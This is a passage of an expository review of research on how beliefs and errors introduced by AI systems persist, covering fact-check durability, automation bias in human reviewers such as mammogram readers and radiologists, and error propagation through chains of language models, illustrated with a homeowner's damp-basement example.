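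Witnesses interviewed by the LLM were also still more confident in their false memories than people who had no interview. This matters in real investigations because an officer may judge a witness partly by how confident she sounds. Chan and colleagues did not correct anyone between the two tests, so the experiment measures only how the influence fades.

### How long corrections last

The basement example is based on the assumption that corrections fade faster than the beliefs they correct. Some corrections do fade very quickly. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested bare FALSE stamps, which lowered the misled group's score by 1.73 points at first but by only 0.53 points a week later, about 31% of the initial effect.

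More detailed corrections seem to last longer. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The role of familiarity in correcting inaccurate information*, asked people to rate their belief in myths and facts, told them which were which, and had them rate the statements again either immediately or after a delay of up to three weeks. Beliefs drifted back towards the myths over time, but less so when the correction had explained in detail why a myth was wrong. The drift was greater among people over 65.

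Two large studies of professional-style fact-checks reached different conclusions about how long their effects last. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Carey and colleagues (2022), in *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*, ran experiments in the United States, Great Britain and Canada. Their fact-checks also reduced false beliefs at first, but the effect did not last into later surveys.

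The topic may explain some of this. During the pandemic, people kept hearing the false claims, or talking to others who believed them, long after they had read a fact-check. People are less likely to go back to believing a claim that nobody repeats.

Neither study shows how well a correction holds against a belief researchers have just planted. In Porter and Wood's experiments, reading the misinformation raised false beliefs by less than 0.07 points, so the fact-checks mostly corrected beliefs people already held. When such a correction fades, people return to an older belief, perhaps one they picked up from friends or years of reading. Dana had no opinion about her basement before she asked the chatbot, so she has less to return to if a correction fades.

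The most durable correction in this literature came from an AI. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory and then talked to an LLM that responded to their specific reasons. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later.

Facts appear to be the main reason these conversations lower belief. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of the debunking model. One was told to supply relevant facts and counterarguments but not to persuade, and it still lowered belief by 11.6 points out of 100. Neither telling people that the AI would try to persuade them nor cutting its replies to about half their usual length made a detectable difference. The effect was much weaker only when the model had to argue without evidence. The use of facts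 might also help explain why the 2024 effect lasted, since Swire and colleagues found that the effects of detailed explanations last longer, but these comparisons do not test durability.

Together, the studies suggest that a detailed rebuttal could outlast an AI's influence. GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions shrank by about 60% in a month, while the effect of debunking conspiracy theories did not measurably shrink over two months. A label with no explanation can lose more than 60% of its effect in a week.

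Subtracting one rate from the other would be a mistake, because the difference may have as much to do with what people hear afterwards as with the conversations themselves. Someone a chatbot has persuaded to support a policy will hear the other side on the news, which pulls her back towards her old opinion, but someone who has learned how aircraft trails form may not meet a new argument for chemtrails for months.

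### Losing a false belief without learning to spot the next one

A correction could also help by making people better at judging the next claim. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*. In three sessions over a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated. They discussed each item with GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to talk them out of wrong answers. Then they judged new items without help.

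Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% while they had the AI's help. On the new items afterwards, it was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes. Rani and colleagues interpret this as growing dependence on the AI.

The drop is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds. In each session, people also judged items without help before talking to the AI, and their accuracy on these did not change significantly over the month. If the AI had damaged their judgement, this accuracy should have fallen too. They may instead have been tired or less careful by the end of each session. All 67 people used the AI, so there was no control group to show how much accuracy would have changed without it.

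The study better supports its more modest conclusion, that people did not learn to recognise fakes. The AI had told them about particular items, and facts about one picture are not much use for judging another. Similarly, Dana learns about a downpipe from the surveyor's letter, but she might still accept the chatbot's next diagnosis, of a boiler fault.

### Reminders and boosters

If people return to false beliefs because they forget the correction, reminding them should help. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2023) corrected a set of false claims and tested 612 people again a month later. Differences in how well people remembered the corrections accounted for about two thirds of the variation in belief regression. Over the month, the number of cases in which people had forgotten that a claim was false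 quadrupled, while cases in which they remembered the correction but believed the claim anyway hardly increased.

That suggests forgetting rather than stubbornness, so a second correction seems worthwhile. It does not prove that repeating the correction would work, because people who care about accuracy might both remember corrections better and hold on to them for other reasons.

Researchers have tested boosters more thoroughly for inoculation, which teaches people about misleading techniques before they meet them. Maertens and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, ran five experiments with 11,759 participants. Text and video lessons could still have an effect after a month, and boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson slowed the effect's decay. But the effects of Carey and colleagues' fact-checks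 did not last, even when people had seen them repeatedly. Reminders may therefore need to include the reasons a claim is false as well as the verdict, although nobody seems to have directly compared reminders with and without reasons after an AI has misled people.

The original influence can also be repeated. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a single conversation's effect shrinks so much that its real-world importance may depend on how often people talk to AI. They have not tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. Unlike a surveyor who writes one letter, a chatbot may repeat its view many times to someone who uses it every day.

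Dana's maintenance file makes this worse because it still contains the chatbot's answer. Anyone who opens the file next year will read about groundwater again, and unless Dana puts the letter and its photograph beside that answer, they will be reminded only of the false claim.

### Misled by an AI, corrected and tested weeks later

No published experiment appears to have deliberately misled people with an AI, corrected some of them, and then measured their beliefs several weeks later against the right comparison groups. The closest studies each lack part of that design.

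In their 2026 experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues corrected every misled participant immediately, so there was no uncorrected group to show how much the false belief would have faded on its own. Contacting the same participants again would show whether their beliefs had risen again, but not how much the correction reduced the long-term effect of being misled.

Hameleers and colleagues did follow people after a fact-check, in their study of deepfakes of politicians, but for no more than a week.

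The 2025 study of political persuasion provides indirect evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues debriefed all participants at the end of the session, and more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Because everyone was debriefed, the study can't show whether the debriefing removed any of the effect. The debriefing was also general, not a rebuttal of what the AI had argued.

The gap probably exists partly because the missing experiment needs a group that goes on believing something false for weeks, and few review boards would allow that for vaccines or conspiracy theories. Researchers could use harmless falsehoods instead. Chan and colleagues left people with wrong memories of a stranger's robbery for a week. In a similar experiment, researchers could correct half of the witnesses and test everyone a month later. As with the warehouse fire, we would learn less from this about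 beliefs that people care about.

Sample size is another obstacle. In the first set of conversations with GPT-4o, the effect a month later was 3.17 points, with a margin of error of about one point even though the study was very large. A correction that permanently removed half of the influence would leave a difference of about 1.6 points. An experiment with 100 people in each group, like the one on trickle-down economics, would almost certainly miss that difference, and researchers might conclude that the correction had worked completely.

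## Studies of human reviewers who work after an AI

Most of the corrections described so far came from people who already knew what the AI had got wrong. A reviewer has to find the error first, often with the AI's answer in view or after months of working with the same system, so the AI may have influenced the reviewer too. Dana's surveyor, for example, had read the word "groundwater" before seeing the basement.

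### Errors that outlast the AI

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they no longer have the AI. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half learned that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and the other half learned the reverse. Everyone had to pass a practice round before starting.

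In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples. About half saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each sample, supposedly from an AI but fixed in advance by the researchers. Fifty labels were right, and the ten wrong ones were all on samples with 40% dark cells. On those ten samples, students who saw the labels made an average of 2.21 errors, compared with 0.69 for students who didn't. Both groups made almost no errors on the other samples. Scores varied widely, so the 2.21 average probably combines many students who ignored the wrong labels with some who followed nearly all of them.

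This is automation bias. Vicente and Matute ran two more online experiments, with 199 and 197 people, to test whether it ended when the labels disappeared. In one, everyone classified another 25 samples without the AI. In the other, half the participants had the AI for their first 40 samples and half had it for their last 40. The table gives error rates on the kind of sample the AI always got wrong.

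| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: never any AI | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, people who had lost the AI still made these errors more than three times as often as people who had never had it. The gap between the groups shrank from 29 points to 13, so about 45% of the AI's effect remained. In the third experiment, the best comparison for the 33% is the 7% among people who worked unaided first, and by that measure nearly 90% of the effect remained. One possible reason for the difference is that the AI in the third experiment was wrong on a quarter of its samples instead of a sixth. These shares don't measure how well a correction works, because the participants only lost the AI and nobody told them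 that the labels had been wrong.

The unaided phase also included new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of these five samples in line with its bias, compared with 2.15 for people who had not used it. The AI users seem to have learned something more general than the right label for one kind of picture, perhaps a different threshold for how many dark cells make a sample positive.

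A participant might have had a sensible reason for this, since a mostly accurate medical AI that keeps calling a certain kind of sample positive may have detected something the rule leaves out. But nothing in the instructions suggested this, and 58% of the assisted people in the second experiment said they had noticed the AI making errors. Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but the unaided phase came in the same session, so it is unknown whether the errors would have lasted until the next day.

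### Warnings before the task

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used the same task to test whether a warning prevents people from picking up the bias. In the first of three experiments, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and others read neither figure. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, some read a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The last one also had a group that read the warning but never used the AI.

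| What people read before starting | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First experiment: 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second experiment: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second experiment: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third experiment: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment: no warning | 35% | 24% |
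| Third experiment: warning, never any AI | 4% | 6% |

In every experiment, people who had read a warning made fewer of the AI's errors after the AI was gone than people who had not. But only the second experiment gives clear evidence by itself. In the first, the groups did not differ reliably once the AI was off. In the third, the unwarned group still did reliably worse than people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not, and Vicente and Matute conclude from this that the warning worked. This argument is weak because the direct comparison between warned and unwarned people was not statistically significant in that experiment either. The results are more convincing together than separately because the difference was in the same direction in all three.

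In the third experiment, the warning also did little while people still had the AI. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the critical samples, eight times the rate of people who worked alone. Once they no longer had the AI, their error rate fell further than the unwarned group's. Perhaps they had followed the AI's labels to save effort, without using them to learn about the disease. The warning did not stop people from classifying the evenly split samples in line with the AI's bias.

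People can estimate an AI's error rate fairly accurately and still follow its errors. In the first experiment, the group that had read no figure guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. Of the three groups' guesses, this was the closest to the true rate of 17%, but this group followed the AI's errors the most.

These warnings were more effective than warning people that a writing assistant was biased, which did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Someone who doubts a label on a tissue sample can check the cells again using a rule, but a writer has no such rule for checking a suggestion about the death penalty.

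### People and AI models that learn from each other

Developers can use reviewers' judgements to train the next AI, so a bias that people pick up from one model could pass to another. Glickman and Sharot studied part of this loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). Fifty people briefly saw groups of twelve faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people judged 53% of all the groups to be more sad.

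The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as sad. The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the faces don't reliably predict a person's answer, a model is more accurate if it leans towards the more common answer. A model trained on accurate labels with the same slight bias towards "sad" did not exaggerate it.

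Another 50 people then worked with the biased model. For each of 300 groups of faces, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could change theirs. In their first answers, which they gave before seeing the model's answer for that group, they called 50.7% of groups sad at the start and 61.4% by the end. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift. When the researchers told people that the model's answers came from a person, the figure reached only 55.3%, so part of the effect depended on believing that the answers came from an AI.

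Most participants could not have reported this influence accurately. In a separate task with moving dots, 120 people said an accurate algorithm had affected them more than a biased one, although both had changed their judgements equally. The accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates, so people can learn a skill from an AI in the same way they learn its errors.

Glickman and Sharot measured the drift while people were still working with the model, so they don't know how long it lasts. They also didn't train a second model on data from the people the first had biased. Errors could plausibly keep growing with every turn of the loop, but this is an extrapolation from a single turn.

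### What mammogram readers miss

Experts have more knowledge to help them recognise an AI's errors. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined the same 60 mammograms twice. They worked alone first, then six weeks later with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The researchers chose cases that were hard for the AI. It missed 14 of the cancers and marked suspicious areas in 14 women without cancer.

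For cancers that the AI missed, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI (about ten of 14 cancers) to 39% with it (about five or six). Eye tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze on fewer points per second with the AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the missed cancers to readers searching less when the AI failed to mark the right area.

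When the AI falsely marked healthy women, readers correctly cleared 39% of them, compared with 21% without the AI. If readers had simply followed the AI, they would have suspected more of these women, not fewer. Perhaps the readers had become less inclined to call anyone back by the second round, which would explain why they both missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The study cannot exclude this because everyone worked alone first. But Hall reports that the readers' eye movements changed only where the AI was wrong, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

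The AI would be wrong much less often in ordinary screening than in this test. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes another study in which AI support improved cancer detection. An AI can thus help readers on average while making them worse at catching the cancers it misses, which are a large part of the reason for having a human reader.

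Showing reviewers what the AI responded to may help. In a study summarised by Human-AI Coevolution, a website that collects research on such effects, six radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the researchers deliberately made cases discordant, automation bias occurred 36% of the time. Highlighting the image areas behind the AI's output roughly halved that rate.

### Trusting an AI too little and too much

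Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance on an AI as accepting its wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting its right advice. The same reviewer can do both. The best evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a study of 227 professional radiologists.

The radiologists judged how likely it was that chest X-rays showed particular conditions, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions shifted their judgements towards them, but their average accuracy did not improve. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident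 that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this by estimating how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

log odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × own log odds + 0.26 × the AI's evidence.

The AI's evidence here is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. Someone who made full use of both sources would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists under-relied on the AI, giving its evidence about a quarter of that weight.

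The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although the AI had examined the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. Taken by itself, the AI's prediction should make the odds four times as high. If the AI has detected something she overlooked, she should move to even odds, or 50%. But if it has only responded to the faint shadow she has already taken into account, she should stay at 20%.

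If she gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, and we set the weight on her own view to 1 for simplicity, she multiplies her odds by 4^0.26, or about 1.4. She ends up at 26% whether the AI has found something new or only repeated what she knew. That is 24 points too low in the first case and 6 points too high in the second.

A radiologist can even revise her estimate in the wrong direction. A middling AI prediction may be higher than the condition's usual rate, so by itself it seems concerning. But if she has already seen a worrying shadow, a middling score from an AI that analyzed the same shadow should reassure her. In the experiment, such uncertain predictions raised radiologists' estimates on average, when correct reasoning would have lowered them.

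Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that giving the AI too little weight would waste some of its value but never make a decision worse, as long as the reviewer allowed for the overlap. Training reviewers to trust the AI more would therefore not address the harmful mistake, which is failing to allow for the overlap.

One result is more reassuring about lasting influence. In part of the experiment, 33 radiologists judged the same patients again in sessions at least two weeks apart. Their judgements moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. This is compatible with the tissue experiments, where people carried a general bias over to new samples within minutes, because the radiologists would have had to remember a prediction about one of 60 patients for at least two weeks.

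### Second opinions and panels of AIs

Second opinions are most useful when the second adviser has not seen the first answer. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a randomised trial that tested the order of advice, in which 70 clinicians either saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own or gave their own first.

The researchers had told the AI to reason independently, but in a sample of 58 cases examined afterwards, it repeated all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. A clinician who had taken a wrong diagnosis from an earlier system might then get the same diagnosis from a second AI and take that as confirmation. The same risk arises when one AI reviews another's output.

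People who receive new advice still give some weight to their initial judgement. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people made forecasts about running a city, received recommendations and then revised their forecasts. When they had advice from two AI sources, their initial judgement carried about a third of the weight in their final answer. The experiment examined how people weigh competing sources, but did not test whether the source they see first has an advantage.

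Liu and Sinchaisri also tried cancelling one AI's error by exaggerating in the other direction. Suppose the right forecast is 100 and a personal AI gives 130. An adviser who expects people to average the two recommendations can give 70, so that they arrive at 100. In the experiment, this adjustment reduced the average error but did not remove it, and it assumed that people would give no weight to their own first guess. It would also mislead anyone who accepted the 70 without having asked the personal AI. A reviewer who overstates a correction to make up for an AI's influence could likewise mislead people whom the AI had not influenced.

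Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make 50 predictions each about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people on a speed date would want to meet again. Participants answered first, saw advice from one, three or five AIs in sequence, then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Advice from three AIs improved accuracy more than advice from one in the income and dating tasks, but five did no better than three. The researchers varied the number of AIs and how human they seemed, and looked at how far the AIs agreed, but did not test whether the order of the advice mattered.

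With three AIs, people's responses depended heavily on whether the AIs all agreed. The table shows what people did when their first answer conflicted with the AI majority's answer.

| Task | Kept a correct answer: AIs unanimous | Kept a correct answer: one AI dissented | Switched to a correct answer: AIs unanimous | Switched to a correct answer: one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
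| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to keep a correct answer, but also more likely to keep a wrong one, so it did not clearly help them tell good advice from bad. In these conflicts, their final accuracy was no higher with a dissenter, and it was slightly lower in the income task. Unanimous AIs may also deserve more trust, since they are more likely to be right.

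How much more evidence several matching AI answers provide than one depends on how independent the AIs are. The researchers had trained all of these AIs on the same 500 cases, so three matching answers were weaker evidence than they would have been from advisers with separate information. A reviewer who sees only that three systems agree cannot tell how independent they are.

### When the reviewer should see the AI's answer

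An organisation can have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, show them the answer from the start, or never show it to them. Researchers often recommend judging first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a proposal that radiologists examine each image and write down their impression before they see the AI's result. The reviewer can then compare her impression with the AI's answer, and anyone who later checks her work can see when she changed her mind.

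Judging first, however, has a mixed record as a protection against influence. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had all committed to an answer, but most still gave up a correct one when three AIs contradicted it. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people answered first every time, but they picked up a bias from the model's earlier answers and brought it to the next set of faces. Classifying 40 tissue samples alone did not protect people either, because they made the AI's errors at a rate of 37% as soon as they began working with it. That practice was on other samples, though, and an unaided judgement of the same sample might have protected them more.

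Few studies directly compare having people judge before they see an AI's advice with showing them the advice alongside the problem. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people judge first and only four showed the advice with the problem (some did both). Agarwal and colleagues used both arrangements with different radiologists and found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnoses.

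Radiologists in that experiment took about 4% longer with the AI's predictions, so showing the answer from the start may not save time. Reviewers may also search less where the AI has marked nothing, as the mammogram readers seem to have done. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they spent 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more, though the heavily marked images may also have been more complicated.

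Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how radiologists actually combine the evidence, most cases are best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who has not seen its prediction, depending on what the AI predicts. Many more cases would benefit from using both if radiologists learned to allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

A reviewer who works without the AI's answer can also avoid its framing. The question in the governors' half page was which membrane quote to accept. Had someone sent the surveyor only the address and the word "damp", she would have started with the whole building instead of a choice between two membranes. But she would not have had any useful observations from the file, and somebody would still have had to compare her findings with the chatbot's and settle the disagreement.

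Hiding an AI's answer on one case does not remove what a reviewer has learned from hundreds of earlier answers. Participants in the tissue experiments still made the AI's errors in the final phase, when they worked without it. A reviewer who has not been using the system may therefore be a safer choice for checking its habitual mistakes than an experienced user who temporarily works without it. This is a reasonable inference from separate results, since none of these experiments compared all three procedures using an AI with a consistent bias.

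According to Vicente and Matute, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that human overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override them. Under a July 2026 amendment, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product legislation, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Awareness may not be enough for effective oversight. In the third warning experiment, 85% of the people who had read the warning and used the AI said they had noticed errors in its recommendations, but as a group they followed it on almost a third of the samples it got wrong.

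## Tests of chains of AI models

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so an organisation may want a second AI model to catch the first one's mistakes before anyone reads them. Many AI systems already pass work along a chain in which one model gathers facts, another analyses them and a third writes them up. Dana's file went through a short chain like this, and the second LLM condensed the groundwater diagnosis without flagging it as doubtful. Researchers have tested longer chains by inserting an error near the start and tracking it to the end. In some of these chains most of the errors remained, while in others the later models removed more than half of the first model's influence.

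### From a false number to finished prose

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four models that writes financial reports. The Researcher takes figures from company filings, the Analyst calculates changes and ratios, the Writer turns these into a few hundred words of prose, and the Reviewer checks the report for consistency without seeing the filings. Right after the Researcher finished, Singh and Pawar changed two or three of its figures for each of 140 questions, 346 figures in all. They changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40%, which usually left them plausible.

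The example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, the amount the company spent producing what it sold. The true figure was $63.1 billion. The table follows the false figure through the chain and shows how often two checkers could spot the planted errors at each stage. One checker was GPT-4o, which acted as an auditor but could not look anything up. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

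| Stage | What the false figure has become | Errors GPT-4o spotted | Errors the program spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Costs were $71.2 billion | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | Costs rose by 8.3% | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | Boeing faced rising costs because of supply problems | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | The same account, approved as well reasoned | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Singh and Pawar describe the figure as laundered. It starts as a bare number that anyone could compare with the filing, but it ends up as part of an explanation, and a reader who doubts the explanation would have to work back through the percentage to find the number. Most of the drop in detection happens early in the chain. The Analyst's calculation alone lowered GPT-4o's detection rate by nearly 12 points, while the Reviewer hardly changed it.

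Some of the decline is probably less worrying than it looks, because a checker can't spot a figure the Writer has left out. When Singh and Pawar reran the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 39% of the false figures were missing from the final reports even though nothing had checked for them. Omitting a false figure isn't the same as correcting it, because a conclusion drawn from it can remain in the text.

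A better auditor catches more errors, but not all of them. Singh and Pawar gave the Researcher's output, where errors are easiest to see, to four other models. The best, Qwen3.5-397B, spotted 87.0% of the errors, and the worst, Llama 3 70B, spotted 51.4%. All the models were better at spotting false percentages than false dollar amounts. A model that can't open the filing can only check whether a number is plausible, as $71.2 billion is for Boeing's spending.

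### Checks at each handoff

In their last experiment, Singh and Pawar compared a chain with no checks, one with a check after the Reviewer, and one with a check at every handoff. In the third chain, each check marked false figures and passed a correction to the next model.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
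| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The check at the end could only flag errors, because no model came after it to repair the report. It could not have lowered the survival rate, so the 2.3-point difference between the first two columns must be chance. The gap between 58.4% and 16.2% therefore mostly reflects whether errors were corrected, which makes it weak support for Singh and Pawar's conclusion that when a check happens matters more than whether it happens.

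A fairer test would send a flagged report back for repair. In the first experiment, the program could still detect 67.1% of the planted errors after the Reviewer had finished. If every repair had worked, no more than about a third of the errors would have survived. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different models, but it suggests that early checks would still have an advantage, though one much smaller than 42 points.

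The researchers also offer a formula for how errors get through. They multiply the shares that each of the three checks missed:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106.

This predicts that about 11% of errors survive, against the 16.2% they measured. They read the last number, 0.893, as a sign that an error is almost impossible to catch once it is part of a narrative. However, the third check scored low mainly because the earlier checks had left only 24.6% of the planted errors in the text. It caught 10.7% of all the planted errors, which is roughly two fifths of those that remained.

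The practical advice to check the first handoff still holds despite this criticism. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and adding the other two raised the total only to 76.9%. The right time for Dana to check the diagnosis was before she pasted it into the file.

These checks had an unusual advantage because Singh and Pawar supplied the program with the correct values. A company could get close to this by automatically comparing figures with the filings, but no table of correct values exists for a topic like damp basements. In about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the next model removed the false number without replacing it with the correct one. This probably explains most of the drop in the quality score. The model that assigned the score judged whether the reports were coherent and had no information about which figures were true. Some of the apparent drop could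 also be noise, since reports with a check at the end scored 0.28 points higher than unchecked ones even though that check changed nothing.

### Later models that have the evidence

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) measured how far a change in one model's opinion carried along a chain of three models, since an opinion has no correct value to compare it with. The chains used various combinations of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model judged whether a politician in Taiwan should lose office in a recall vote, on a scale from −1 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favour). For each of the 32 cases, every model received the same background articles and public statements.

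In some chains, the first model also read a small amount of one-sided material, which moved its opinion by 0.171 compared with a matching chain that never saw the material. The first model then passed its opinion and a written reason to the second, which passed its own to the third. The second model's opinion differed from its counterpart's by 0.105, and the third's by 0.078. Since both chains had the same evidence, the third model's difference is a residual influence, equal to 46% of the original shift.

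The later models sometimes moved back towards their own conclusions, rather than simply drifting towards the middle of the scale. Hsu and colleagues knew what each model concluded from the evidence alone. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the opinion a model received differed from that conclusion. The receiving model then moved away from the inherited opinion 42% of the time, and on average it went about a quarter of the way back to its own conclusion. It made larger corrections when the disagreement was larger. The researchers call this re-anchoring, though they did not distinguish whether models were returning to the evidence on a particular politician or to their usual leaning.

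Re-anchoring was far from complete. In 58% of those 366 handoffs, the receiver kept the opinion it had been sent. The second handoff removed less of the shift than the first, so the shift might level off well above zero in a longer chain. Models repeated an opinion 76% of the time when it came from a copy of themselves, compared with 53% when it came from a different model.

The effect depended heavily on what the message contained. The researchers reran the chains with different message contents and measured how far the later models' opinions ended up from those they formed from the evidence alone. The gap was 0.097 with the full message, 0.067 with the written reason but no rating, and 0.021 with the rating and a confidence score but no reason. The written reasons could still reveal which side the first model was on, so this doesn't prove that the arguments themselves persuaded the later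 models. Fewer than 5% of the first model's reasons repeated a specific claim from the one-sided material, so a reviewer who searched the messages for borrowed claims would have found very few, even though the later models' opinions had shifted.

### Varying what a later model can see

The financial Reviewer had only the text to work from, while the models judging politicians had the evidence. This could explain why the financial chain let most errors through and the political chain removed over half of the shift. But the experiments also used different models, and one tracked numbers while the other tracked opinions. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation by changing only what the later stages could see.

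The chain worked through 120 difficult arithmetic word problems in four stages. In runs with a planted error, the first stage always produced a false intermediate step and a wrong answer. In one version, each later stage received only the previous stage's message, while in another it also received the original problem. The table gives accuracy with the planted error as a share of the same chain's accuracy without it.

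| Model | Later stages see only the previous message | Later stages also see the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 37% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 71% |
| Phi-4 | 23% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 96% |

The planted error had no statistically reliable effect on Llama, which solved few of the problems anyway, so the evidence comes from the other three models. Most of the benefit came from showing the problem to the stage right after the error. When Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the problem with a blank, Qwen3-14B's figure fell to 22%, so the improvement came from the content of the problem, not from a longer prompt.

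The experiment also included an inspector, a model whose only task was to find mistakes. Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector could read the problem than when it could not. When it could not read the problem, the inspector changed no answers on the two Qwen models. On Phi-4 and Llama, it lowered accuracy by 19 and 13 points when the chain contained no planted error. Giving the inspector the full history of earlier messages along with the problem did not help, presumably because the history includes the error.

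This remedy works because a later model can solve the problem again from the beginning, so the chain may be unnecessary. When no error was planted, a single request to Qwen3-14B solved 83% of the problems, while the four-stage chain solved 57%. The chain also did worse than a single request on two of the other three models.

Chains make more sense when a task needs several tools or more documents than fit in one request, and in these cases a later model can look up evidence. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a statistical model to predict which stage of a chain was handling errors worst, then gave that stage documents retrieved for the original question. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 points compared with no retrieval, and the chain processed 16% more text. The documents may also have helped the chain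 with questions it would have got wrong even without an inherited error, so the gain may not all be correction.

### Following a wrong message despite the evidence

A later model may not use the evidence it is given. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a single handoff in which one model drafted an answer and a second received the draft along with enough evidence to answer correctly. Most tasks were questions about supplied texts, but one set required database queries. The researchers tested five models as the receiver and compared each one's answers with and without the draft.

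When given a draft, the receivers got 297 (11.1%) of the 2,667 items wrong that they could reliably solve without one. In the worst combination of model and task, the figure was 32%. Many of the drafts were correct, so the error rate after a wrong draft must be higher than 11.1%. The researchers examined 82 of the errors and found that in 77 of them the receiver had adopted the draft's mistake, so confusion from extra text doesn't explain most of these errors. Some receivers quoted the right evidence in their reasoning and still gave the wrong answer.

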